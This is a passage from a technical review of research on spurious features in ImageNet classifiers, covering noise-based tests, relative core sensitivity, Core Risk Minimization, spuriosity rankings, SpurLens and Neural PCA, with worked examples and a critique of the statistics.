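Singla and Feizi's main example is the drake, a male duck, which the standard ResNet-50 labels correctly 95.4% of the time. Adding noise to either of the two spurious regions, one of which is water, lowers accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for a core region such as the bird's head. In the table, the size of the noise is the distance between the original and the altered photograph. The last two columns give a second run with stronger noise on the core regions.

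| Neuron | Workers' label | Size of noise at σ = 0.25 | Photographs lost (of 65) | Size of stronger noise | Photographs lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | Core | 28.9 | 0 | 55.6 | 5 |
| 1113 | Core | 36.6 | 1 | 60.4 | 11 |
| 1339 | Core | 32.9 | 3 | 54.7 | 11 |
| 925 | Spurious | 47.5 | 27 | | |
| 341 | Spurious | 55.2 | 30 | | |

In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This count is generous because it compares each class's most damaging spurious region with its least damaging core region. The drake class alone has six such pairs. Singla and Feizi don't count how many classes have an equally large gap in the other direction.

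They also define two overall scores. Core accuracy is a classifier's accuracy when noise covers the spurious regions and the core features are intact. Spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise covers the core regions. A classifier that relied on the object would have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. They merge multiple masks of the same kind in a photograph by taking the highest value at each pixel.

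They calculated both for four standard models: ResNet-50, a wider version of it, and two sizes of EfficientNet. At every noise level, all four lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious regions as from noise on the core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that these models don't distinguish between core and spurious regions when they predict a class. A class's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy with noise added. For example, one of the models got every "ostrich" and every "triumphal arch" right on clean images. With very strong noise on the spurious regions ($\sigma = 2$), it still got about 40% of the arches right but almost none of the ostriches.

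### Does the noise test show what a classifier relies on?

Singla and Feizi added noise to regions instead of blacking them out because the models had never trained on photographs with blacked-out regions, so a drop in accuracy might come from the strangeness of the image. Noise keeps the content visible and also occurs in real cameras. Inaccurate masks also matter less with noise than with blacking out.

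The other objection is that the same $\sigma$ adds more noise in total to a larger region, and water fills more of a photograph than a duck's head does. For 14 of the 34 classes, Singla and Feizi strengthened the noise on the core region until the total noise in the two regions roughly matched. They also show a fifteenth class, "band aid", where the totals were already close. There, the number of correctly classified photographs fell by 4 with noise on a core region and by 28 with noise on a spurious one.

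They report "similar trends", which is true of most of these classes but not all. With matched noise, noise in the spurious region still does more damage in 11 of the 15 classes, and the gap is still at least 20 points in 7. The result reverses for two birds, the coucal and the jacamar. The model now gets 27 and 25 fewer photographs right with noise in the core region, and 18 and 14 fewer with noise in the spurious region. The bulbul is nearly a tie, at 19 to 18. The result also reverses for the house finch, at 39 to 16, but its drop at the stronger noise level is listed as 60% for both regions, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

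Matching the total amount of noise also biases the comparison, this time against small regions, because the same total is stronger at each pixel when the region is smaller. Since matching the strength per pixel disadvantages large regions, the results to trust are those that hold under both methods, as they do for the drake, the band aid and the wok.

A harder problem is that noise doesn't remove the cue. The argument for noise is that it leaves the water visible, but this means the classifier can still use the water. If accuracy falls anyway, the noise itself may be responsible, because it could look like the texture of another class and raise that class's logit even if the water had contributed nothing. The test shows that the classifier's output depends on what is in that region, but not that the water was helping it recognise the duck. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids the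 problem by testing classifiers on real photographs that show the cue without the object.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate noise. A later experiment added noise to a background cue for the three-toed sloth in 65 photographs. With the noise, the standard ResNet-50 classified 42 fewer photographs correctly, while a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other) classified only 3 fewer correctly. CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, went from 44 correct to none. These results don't show whether the transformer ignores the background or copes better with noise.

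### A second version of the test

The later experiment comes from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, in which Singla and colleagues extend the dataset to all 1,000 classes and acknowledge several flaws in the first test. The first test measured core and spurious accuracy on different photographs, so the two numbers weren't comparable. The spurious masks were less reliable than the core masks, and the two could overlap. In one example, a mask meant for the background also covers much of the object. The core masks also often missed part of the object.

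In the new version, both accuracies come from the same photographs, and only the core masks matter. Singla and colleagues expand each core mask by 30 pixels in every direction, about the width of one cell in the network's 7-by-7 grid, and treat everything outside it as spurious. They also combine the two accuracies into one score, relative core sensitivity (RCS), to allow for differences in noise tolerance:

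$$\text{RCS} = \frac{\text{acc}^{(C)} - \text{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

Here $\text{acc}^{(C)}$ is core accuracy, $\text{acc}^{(S)}$ is spurious accuracy and $\bar a$ is their average. The denominator is the widest gap possible with that average. For example, a standard ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, which average 71%. The widest possible gap with this average is 58 points, between 100% and 42%. The actual gap is 26.9 points, so the RCS is 0.46.

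Singla and colleagues tested 42 models at $\sigma = 0.25$. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Points lost, noise outside the core | Points lost, noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 7.7 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (radius 3) | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 |
| Swin-T (a vision transformer) | 92.2% | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.23 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 73.1% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 0.12 |

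All 42 models lose more accuracy from noise on the core region than from noise elsewhere. The earlier finding that standard models lose about as much from either did not hold with the better masks and larger set of classes. However, the new masks may bias the comparison toward larger losses from core noise, because an expanded core mask includes some of the surroundings and leaves less area outside.

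Singla and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the RCS, which averages 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNet. They conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features. I am cautious about this ranking.

The formula assumes that core accuracy could reach 100%, which is unlikely for a network that gets 92% of the clean photographs right. This assumption matters most for models that barely react to noise. Swin-T loses about eight times as much accuracy from noise on the core as from noise outside it, while the ResNet-50 loses only four and a half times as much. Comparing these losses directly makes Swin-T look less dependent on the surroundings, although its RCS is half the ResNet-50's. CLIP ranks last of the four by either measure.

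*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022), which introduced this way of adjusting for noise tolerance, found that transformers become less sensitive to backgrounds as the noise gets stronger. A ranking at one value of $\sigma$ may therefore not hold at another.

Singla and colleagues also checked the role of spurious features without adding noise. For each class, they compared the photographs that the robust ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to it with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs activated the spurious neurons more strongly and the core neurons less strongly, while 17 classes showed the opposite pattern. The model labelled one fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. This comparison uses unaltered photographs, but it shows only a correlation and concerns only the robust model.

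### Training with noise outside the object

If noise can expose a dependence on the surroundings, it might also help to train it away. Singla and colleagues call their training method Core Risk Minimization. It replaces the ordinary objective with

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $c$ is now the core mask, $z$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $f_\theta$ is the network in training. The object stays clean and the rest of the photograph gets noisy, so the network has to find the label mostly from the object. Where the mask is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. That lets the surroundings count when the object is hidden, as with a matchstick behind its flame.

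This takes far more masks than the first dataset had. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website offers 6,405,835, five for each of the 1,281,167 photographs in the expanded dataset. Many must be poor, because activation maps mean little for photographs that barely activate the neuron. Crowd workers checked samples from the 260 photographs that most activated each neuron, and about 1.1 million core masks passed this check.

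Adding noise to every training batch made the networks worse on clean photographs, so Singla and colleagues add it to only about half of the batches. They also try penalizing the gradient of the loss outside the core, which discourages the network from reacting to small changes there. The table gives averages over four training runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
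|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

Core accuracy rises by almost 12 points with both techniques, without lowering clean accuracy. Spurious accuracy falls slightly, so the network hasn't simply become tolerant of noise everywhere. But the test uses the same kind of noise in much the same places as training, so a network could do well by learning to rely on the clean part of a noisy photograph, and still use the background when the whole photograph is clean. To find out whether the network relies less on spurious features in normal use, you would have to test it on ordinary photographs that lack them.

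### Fifteen classes without a core feature

The expanded labelling left 15 classes with no core feature among their top five neurons, and therefore no core mask. Besides the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, they include the hockey puck, snorkel, ski, balance beam, howler monkey and baseball player. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had crowd workers outline the objects in these classes by hand, which avoids the coarse masks. The dataset has 19,097 training and 750 validation photographs, and the tests use the validation photographs, which the classifiers hadn't trained on.

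With an exact outline, you can remove the object and check whether the classifier still predicts its class. Moayeri and colleagues painted the object grey, painted a grey box over it to hide its shape as well, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the photograph. They tested a ResNet-50 and DeiT, a small vision transformer, after retraining the last layer of each on the 15 classes.

| Model | Object intact | Object grey | Grey box | Neighbouring piece |
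|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% |
| DeiT | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% |

So the ResNet-50 still predicts the original class for about two thirds of the photographs after the object is removed. These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because the models were limited to 15 classes. If a picture shows ice and players but no puck, "hockey puck" is the best of the 15. But the original DeiT, with all 1,000 classes available, also predicted the missing object more than half the time with every removal method. This was several times its rate on a comparison set of 20 more typical classes, such as common animals and vehicles.

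The noise test gave similar results for these 15 classes. Noise on the background often lowered accuracy more than noise on the object, which made the normalised score negative. Singla and Feizi had reported the same pattern for the drake, but this test used hand-drawn outlines and equal amounts of noise. Models therefore seem to depend heavily on the surroundings for some classes, though the 42-model results make it doubtful that they do so across ImageNet in general.

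One possible reason is that the objects in the photographs are mostly small and often off-centre. The usual preparation for ImageNet models keeps only a central square of each photograph, which can cut away much of the object, and sometimes all of it. A classifier can then be right only by using the surroundings, so a high score on such a photograph reflects the behaviour that the researchers want to discourage.

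Moayeri and colleagues also tried to reduce the dependence by retraining the last layer, using Core Risk Minimization and a training set balanced between strong and weak spurious cues. Using both lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy under the grey box from 69.39% to 63.64%, an improvement because the box hides the object. It also lowered accuracy on intact photographs from 94.25% to 91.31%. Retraining only the last layer changes how the network weighs its existing features, so it can't add a puck detector that the earlier layers never learned.

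### Object size and removed patches in 2025

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) follow up the point about small objects by studying how an object's size and position affect a classifier's reliance on the background. They find that ImageNet favours large, centred objects, and that an object's size and position are related to the strength of the spurious cues around it. They also test existing training methods designed to improve performance on the groups of images a classifier handles worst, and conclude that the problem needs more specialised methods.

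Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, address the objection that noise and grey boxes put something new into the image. A vision transformer turns a photograph into a list of patches, 196 in their case, and can process the list with one patch missing. They remove each patch in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Then they compare the patches inside a box around the object with those outside it. One of their scores is

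$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest fall from a patch outside the box}}{\text{largest fall from a patch inside the box}},$$

so a value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second score compares the average falls.

They find that transformers with the same architecture differ substantially depending on how they were trained. In some ImageNet classes, several models depend strongly on things outside the box, including watermarks. Removing one patch works better for a compact cue such as a watermark than for water or sky, which may cover a hundred patches, because the other ninety-nine still show the cue. The method also doesn't work on a ResNet, which needs a complete grid of pixels.

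## Spuriosity rankings: sorting real images by their spurious cues

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, revised 2023) sorts real photographs by their spurious cues instead of altering them with noise, grey boxes or missing patches. For example, most otters in ImageNet are probably in or near water, but a few may be sitting on a lawn. If you rank the otter photographs by how much water they show, you can compare a classifier's accuracy on those with the most and the least water.

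### Labels for all 1,000 classes

To sort a class's images this way, you need to know which neurons detect its spurious features. Singla and Feizi had labels for only 232 classes. For Core Risk Minimization, Singla and colleagues had crowd workers label the top five neurons for each of the other 768 classes, which added 3,840 pairs of class and neuron. The workers judged 468 of these pairs to be spurious.

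The two rounds add up to 628 spurious pairs, including 160 from the first, but the published total is 630 out of 5,000. The published number of core pairs, 4,370, is two lower than the sum from the rounds, so two labels probably changed from core to spurious, which makes no practical difference. The share of spurious pairs was 14% in the first round and 12% in the second, so the first 232 classes were less unusual than their selection might suggest.

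The 630 pairs cover 357 classes. The other 643 classes have no known spurious features and so no rankings, though examining more than five neurons per class might reveal some such features.

### Scoring an otter

The spuriosity of an image is the average strength of its class's spurious features, after putting them on a common scale:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{j\in S(c)} \frac{r_j(x)-\mu_{c,j}}{\sigma_{c,j}}$$

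Here $S(c)$ is the set of neurons labelled spurious for class $c$, $r_j(x)$ is the response of neuron $j$ to image $x$, and $\mu_{c,j}$ and $\sigma_{c,j}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's response over the photographs of the class. Each fraction therefore measures how many standard deviations the cue's strength is above or below the class average.

Suppose that "otter" has two spurious features, water and rocks. All of these numbers are invented.

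| | Water | Rocks | Spuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response over otter photographs | 1.2 | 0.5 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.25 | |
| Response to an otter in a lake | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Response to an otter on a lawn | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.05 |

For the otter in the lake, the water neuron's response is (1.8 − 1.2) / 0.4 = 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, and the rocks neuron's is (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.25 = −0.4, which average 0.55. For the otter on the lawn, the two values are −2.5 and −1.6, which average −2.05, so this photograph goes near the bottom of the list. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the water neuron from dominating the ranking just because its responses vary more.

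When a class has more than one cue, averaging can give very different images the same spuriosity. A photo of an otter in deep water with no rocks in sight could score +2 for water and −2 for rocks, which average to 0, the same as a photo with ordinary amounts of both. The middle of a ranking is therefore hard to interpret, but the two ends are clearer, because a photo ranks there only if its cues are strong or weak on average.

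The score is also relative to the class. If every photograph of a seat belt shows a car window, the lowest-ranked ones still show a window, just a smaller or darker one. The ranking can find photographs without the cue only if the dataset contains them.

### The spurious gap in 89 models

The ranking comes from the robust ResNet-50, but you can use it to test any classifier. For a given class, Moayeri and colleagues take the ten validation photographs with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. A model's spurious gap is its accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A model that recognises nine of the ten otters with the strongest spurious cues and seven of the ten with the weakest has a spurious gap of 20 percentage points.

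Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models on photographs with strong and weak spurious cues. Accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the photographs with weak cues, and even the best models did worse on them. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. A model with a modest average gap can still depend heavily on the surroundings in a few classes, so a list of its worst classes may be more useful than the average.

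The gap for one model in one class is very imprecise. If the true accuracies are 80% and 60%, the standard error of the difference with ten photographs on each side is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{10}+\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{10}} = 0.20,$$

or 20 points, which is as large as the gap itself. Averaged over 357 classes, the error shrinks to about one point. So the finding that models do worse without the cues is solid, but a gap of 20 points for a particular model on otters means little until someone tests it on more otters.

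### Does the data matter more than the training method?

The models also tend to have large gaps in the same classes. Moayeri and colleagues compared the class gaps of each pair of models and found a mean correlation of 0.69. They label this number $r$ in the main text but $r^2$ in an appendix. One model's gaps account for about 48% of the variance in another's if it is $r$, or 69% if it is $r^2$ (which would make $r$ about 0.83).

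They conclude that a model's biases depend much more on its training data than on how it learned. This makes sense because if otters appear with water in the training photographs, water is useful evidence for both a convolutional network and a transformer.

However, the models may agree partly because they are all tested on the same 20 photographs of each class. Suppose that spurious cues had no effect, and that a quarter of the photographs were so blurred or badly labelled that every model got them wrong and the rest right. Some classes would by luck have more bad photographs among their bottom ten, and others among their top ten. The class gaps would then vary with a standard deviation of about 19 points, but all 89 models would have the same gaps, so the correlation would be 1.

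This can't explain why average accuracy is lower without the cues, because chance is equally likely to raise accuracy at either end of the ranking. But it raises both the correlation between models and the variance between classes, the two numbers the conclusion is based on. You could remove the effect by splitting each class's photographs in half and measuring one model on each half. If the correlation stayed high, it would have to come from the classes and not from individual photographs.

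Another difficulty is that most of these ImageNet models learned from the same photographs. Their agreement suggests that architecture and training method make a limited difference, but showing that data matters requires varying the training data.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* compares versions of several architectures, including EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, trained only on ImageNet with versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. The pretrained versions were generally harder to fool with a spurious cue. This supports Moayeri and colleagues, but more accurate models also tended to be harder to fool, so some of the benefit may come from higher accuracy in general.

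The noise test gives less consistent results. In Singla and colleagues' tests, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 have almost the same accuracy on clean photographs (87.2% and 87.6%), but with noise outside the object, EfficientNet-B4 gets 91.2% right and Inception-V4 gets 81.9%. Training without labels made ResNets look more dependent on the surroundings and transformers look less dependent. These differences may partly reflect how well the models tolerate noise, but they are a reason to think the training method may matter.

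### When the cue lowers accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues found a negative spurious gap in 15.7% of the 357 classes, which would be 56 classes. Models recognised these classes better when the cue was weak, although you would expect a cue that usually accompanies a class to help. The largest negative gap they report is for "car wheel", where accuracy is 54.2% lower when the cue is strong. With ten photographs at each end, one model's gap has to be a multiple of 10 points, so this figure must be an average over models.

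They explain negative gaps by feature collision, where a cue for one class is also a feature of another. For example, the flower neuron from earlier is spurious for "monarch butterfly" and core for "daisy". Suppose its weight is 0.8 in the monarch logit and 2.0 in the daisy logit (again, invented numbers). If its response rises by 1, the daisy logit gains 1.2 on the monarch logit. A monarch on a large, bright flower may then be labeled "daisy", even though the flower also raises the monarch logit.

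For the class "car wheel", a strong cue probably means the photograph shows a lot of the car. ImageNet also has classes for several kinds of car and for parts such as the grille, and a photograph of a whole sports car fits "sports car" at least as well as "car wheel". If the photograph is labeled "car wheel" and the classifier answers "sports car", the answer would count as an error only because ImageNet allows one label per photograph.

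Moayeri and colleagues link negative gaps to mislabelled images, and checked their results against ReaL, a later relabelling of the validation photographs that allows several labels per image. A strongly negative gap may therefore be a sign of problems in the dataset. If the photographs with strong cues mostly contain another valid object, an engineer should correct the labels before changing the model.

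Negative gaps can also cancel positive ones in the average. Two classes with gaps of +40 and −40 average to zero, even though the surroundings affect the model's accuracy in both. A small average gap is therefore reassuring only if the individual gaps are small too.

### Are the low-spuriosity photographs simply harder?

An otter photographed away from water may also have dry fur or an unusual pose, or it may be a stuffed animal in a museum. If objects in unusual settings tend to look unusual themselves, a classifier that ignored the background completely could still have a positive spurious gap.

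The negative gaps suggest that this explanation is incomplete. If photographs with weak cues were always harder, accuracy would be lower on them in every class, but it is higher in 56. Greater difficulty could still account for some of the gap in the other classes.

Evidence from other datasets suggests that it sometimes does. CounterAnimal, described in *SwordBench* (2026), contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with common and uncommon backgrounds. CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, does clearly worse on the uncommon group. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on these photographs with a method that isolates the animal from its background. For two large models, the gaps between the groups were around 10% and 6% with or without the method. Isolating the animal should have narrowed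 these gaps if the background had caused them, so the animals themselves must be harder to recognise in the photographs with uncommon backgrounds, at least for these two models.

Object size could also make the spurious gap understate the model's dependence on the cue. A close-up of an otter leaves little room for water, so it would have low spuriosity but probably be easy to recognise. *Corner Cases* avoids this problem by constructing images in which object size can change independently of the background. To choose backgrounds with strong or weak cues, it removes the objects from photographs, fills in the holes and checks how often a network still predicts the original class. This gives more control than sorting real photographs, but the pasted images may look unnatural.

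*Sebra* (2025) instead ranks images by when a network learns them during training, on the premise that images with fewer spurious cues are harder to learn. It steers the training to keep the order close to this pattern, and nobody has to label neurons. But a blurred otter in a lake may also be hard to learn, even though the lake is a spurious cue, so the ranking has to separate missing cues from other causes of difficulty. Moayeri and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem, because it depends on what the spurious neurons respond to and not on whether a classifier succeeds.

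A better comparison would use pairs of photographs in which the core neurons respond about equally strongly and only the responses of the spurious neurons differ. The 50 validation photographs per class may not include enough good pairs, but the 1,300 training photographs per class could provide them for a classifier that wasn't trained on ImageNet.

### Other datasets without new adversarial training

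The work described so far depends on a robust model trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it searches for damaging alterations to the images, so someone with a dataset of faces or birds may not want to repeat it.

Moayeri and colleagues show that this isn't always necessary. They keep the robust network's neurons unchanged and train only a new final layer to predict the new dataset's labels from the 2,048 neural features. The layer's weights show which neurons contribute most to each new class, and the labelling and sorting then work as before.

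For a task with two classes, the new layer has only 2 × 2,048 weights and two constants, or 4,098 numbers to fit. Since the neurons don't change, you only have to run the photographs through the network once.

They tried this on Waterbirds, where the background is known in advance to be the spurious cue, and on two face datasets, CelebA and UTKFace. In CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour, the method revealed a link with skin colour. A classifier could use skin colour as evidence for hair colour and then make more mistakes on people with an unusual combination of the two.

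Singla and Feizi warned about signals with no particular location, such as race, so this result is better than you might expect. Skin colour has a location, so a heatmap can show it, but a cue that depended on the overall shape of a face might still be difficult to see.

The shortcut also limits what you can find. The neurons learned to detect patterns, such as fur, water and flowers, that help with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the new layer can only combine them. If a hospital's X-ray machine leaves a faint mark that none of the 2,048 neurons responds to, the method won't find it, even if a network trained on X-rays could use it. Finding nothing is therefore less informative when a dataset looks very different from ImageNet.

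### Retraining the last layer on photographs with weak cues

You can also use a ranking to find photographs that could reduce a model's dependence on the cue. Moayeri and colleagues retrain only the final layer of a classifier, using the photographs with the lowest spuriosity in each class. This closes the spurious gap but lowers overall accuracy by 1 to 3%. The baselines they tried did not close the gap.

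The idea builds on *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which showed that retraining the last layer can make ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds and texture. This can only work if the earlier layers already detect the object. The rankings supply suitable images for the retraining without anyone having to label each image's background.

The invented plate network shows how this can work. It gave the empty plate a logit of 1.3 for "plate" and 1.75 for "Petri dish" because it relied on food. When you train a final layer with the usual loss, each weight changes in proportion to its neuron's response. The food neuron doesn't respond to an empty plate, so its weight stays the same, while the rim neuron's weight goes up.

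Suppose the rim's weight for "plate" rises from 2.0 to 3.0 and nothing else changes. The empty plate's logit for "plate" becomes 3.0 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.2, which is higher than the 1.75 for "Petri dish". The network still classifies the full plate correctly, with a logit of 3.4. Food still raises the logit for "plate", but the network can now classify the empty plate correctly without it.

The change can also cause new mistakes. For example, an image of a Petri dish with a clear rim and little visible glass might have responses of 0.8 for the rim and 0.2 for the glass. Its logit for "Petri dish" is 1.8. The retraining raises its logit for "plate" from 1.1 to 1.9, so the network, which used to classify the image correctly, now calls the dish a plate. Errors like this may account for some of the lost accuracy.

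The loss of accuracy also depends on which photographs you test. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time when the cue is present and 70% when it's absent, and retraining brings both to 86%. Overall accuracy falls from 88% to 86% if 90% of the test photographs have the cue, but rises from 80% to 86% if only half do. Retraining raises overall accuracy whenever fewer than 80% of the photographs have the cue. ImageNet's test photographs contain the usual cues about as often as its training photographs do, so testing on them is likely to make retraining look worse than it would where the cues are rarer.

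This also means the repair isn't always worth making. If a cue will be just as common in use as it was in training, relying on it helps the classifier, and closing the gap only lowers accuracy. For classes with negative gaps, models already classify the lowest-ranked photographs more accurately, so it isn't clear that training on more of them would help.

### Two opposite results for CLIP

The results of the noise test and the spurious gap differ most sharply for CLIP. CLIP can label photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which is known as zero-shot classification. It turns the photograph and captions that name each class into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose captions best match the photograph. In the noise test, Singla and colleagues found that CLIP's vision transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of all 42 models, and concluded that these transformers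 are highly susceptible to spurious features. They suggest that using text may introduce an extra weakness.

Moayeri and colleagues' figures show that zero-shot CLIP is unusually robust to the loss of spurious cues. The paper's introduction states the opposite, but the appendix is consistent with the figures.

Some of the poor result in the noise test comes from the architecture, since Singla and colleagues found that ordinary vision transformers of the same two designs also score low. The ratio in the table is the loss from noise on the object divided by the loss from noise elsewhere, and a low ratio suggests more dependence on the surroundings.

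| Model | Accuracy without noise | Points lost, noise outside the core | Points lost, noise on the core | Ratio | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 5.2 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.27 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 7.3 | 17.7 | 2.4 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.6% | 5.1 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 0.12 |

CLIP still looks worse than an ordinary transformer, but the difference is small for the second design. CLIP also starts from a much lower accuracy, so more of its correct answers may be borderline ones that any disturbance could reverse.

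Later research supports both sides. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether models could tell real photographs of a class from distractors that contain only a spurious cue. CLIP was better at this than linear classifiers, but it did much worse with words printed in the image and with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. So the text seems to introduce weaknesses, as Singla and colleagues suspected, but they are mostly of a different kind.

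However, CLIP clearly uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on Waterbirds, CLIP recognises 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. The same birds appear on both backgrounds, so harder birds can't explain the difference. CLIP's lower accuracy on CounterAnimal also suggests this, although the results for the two large models showed that not all of that gap comes from the background.

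The most likely explanation is that these tests use different cues. Moayeri and colleagues' cues come from a network trained on ImageNet, so they are the patterns that accompany each class there. Most of the other models were trained on the same photographs and picked up the same patterns. CLIP was trained on captioned images from elsewhere, where an otter may appear with different things, so it can be robust to ImageNet's cues while depending on others that aren't in the ranking. CounterAnimal, by contrast, was designed to capture backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy.

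If this is right, a small spurious gap shows only that a model doesn't depend on the cues in the list. To compare CLIP fairly with an ImageNet model, you would need to find each model's cues separately and then test both models on both lists.

### From neurons to named cues

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) extends the spurious gap to multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Their group at the University of Maryland had worked on the earlier rankings. They say they changed the method partly because the earlier one found no cue for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes.

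GPT-4 and an object detector replace the robust model and the crowd workers. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and filters out any that are part of the object. For each remaining cue, the detector gives every photograph a confidence score for the cue's presence, and these scores determine the photographs' ranking. The model under test then answers yes or no to whether the object is in the image. The spurious gap is the share of "yes" answers for the highest-ranked photographs minus the share for the lowest-ranked.

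The cues have names from the start, so nobody has to interpret a feature attack. But GPT-4 can only suggest things it associates with the object, so the older problem of having to think of the cue in advance partly returns. The filters also remove cues that the detector would struggle with, such as sunlight. A neuron, by contrast, can respond to a texture or a kind of lighting that no one would think to name.

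For each object, Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap. The largest of up to 32 noisy gaps will usually be positive even if none of the cues matters, so they compared their results with a random baseline and found that the real gaps were larger. They also warn against using the gaps to compare models.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised 88.0% of the objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, when the strongest spurious cue was present, and 67.6% when it was absent. Using the prompt to tell a model about the spurious features did not help much.

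They also measure the gap on photographs that don't contain the object. Here a "yes" is always wrong, and the difficulty of recognising the object can't explain the gap. Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, reported a fire hydrant seven times as often when shown a street without one as when shown a random image without one. GPT-4o-mini's false reports were 26 times as common when the spurious cue was present. ImageNet's validation photographs can't provide this test for a classifier, because every photograph in a class is supposed to show its object, so someone has to collect photographs that contain the cue but not the object.

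## Neural PCA and Spurious ImageNet: cues that trigger a class on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Yannic Neuhaus, Maximilian Augustin, Valentyn Boreiko and Matthias Hein collected photographs for 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph contains a cue for the class but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. If a classifier still predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone must be enough to trigger that prediction. To find the cues, they also used a robust ResNet-50, but examined combinations of neurons, computed separately for each class, instead of single neurons.

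### Feeders and water jets

Neuhaus and colleagues call an image feature, such as a feeder, correlated with a class if it often appears with the class object but also appears without it. They call it spurious only if a classifier has learned to use it as evidence for the class, and harmful if it makes the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Many spurious features are harmless in this sense, and people also use context to become more confident about what they see.

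One of the two ways a harmful feature can mislead a classifier is a spurious class extension, in which the classifier predicts class $c$ for images in $S \setminus O_c$, which show the feature without the object. For example, it predicts "hummingbird" for a feeder with no bird. In ImageNet's training photographs, hummingbird feeders appear only in the hummingbird class, so if the test photographs are similar, the problem can't be detected from test accuracy.

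A spurious shared feature is a cue that accompanies two classes but is more common in one. For example, fireboats and fountains both have jets of water, but the jets appear more often in the fireboat photographs. The classifier then labels many fountains "fireboat", so it predicts $c$ for images in $S \cap O_d$, where $d$ is the other class. These errors do lower test accuracy, so Barlow could in principle find them among the false positives for "fireboat".

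One cue can both trigger a class on its own and override the correct class. Neuhaus and colleagues show that classifiers label some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though ImageNet has a class for bees. The feeder has parts that imitate flowers, and both animals appear with flowers.

### Splitting a logit into components

Singla and Feizi rank neurons by their average contribution to the logit, which favours features that most photographs of a class share. Most hummingbird training photographs do not show a feeder; about 15% show one, and another 15% show part of one. Neural PCA adapts principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to find how the photographs of a class differ from each other.

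The first step is to multiply each neural feature by its weight for the class:

$$\psi_{c,j}(x) = w_{c,j}\, r_j(x), \qquad z_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} \psi_{c,j}(x) + b_c$$

Each photograph now has a list of 2,048 contributions, $\psi_c(x)$, which add up to the logit minus the constant. A neuron whose weight for the class is near zero contributes almost nothing, however much its response varies.

The second step is to subtract the average list for the class, $\bar\psi_c$, and calculate how the contributions vary together over the class's training photographs:

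$$\Sigma_c = \sum_{x \in \text{class } c} \big(\psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c\big)\big(\psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c\big)^{\top}$$

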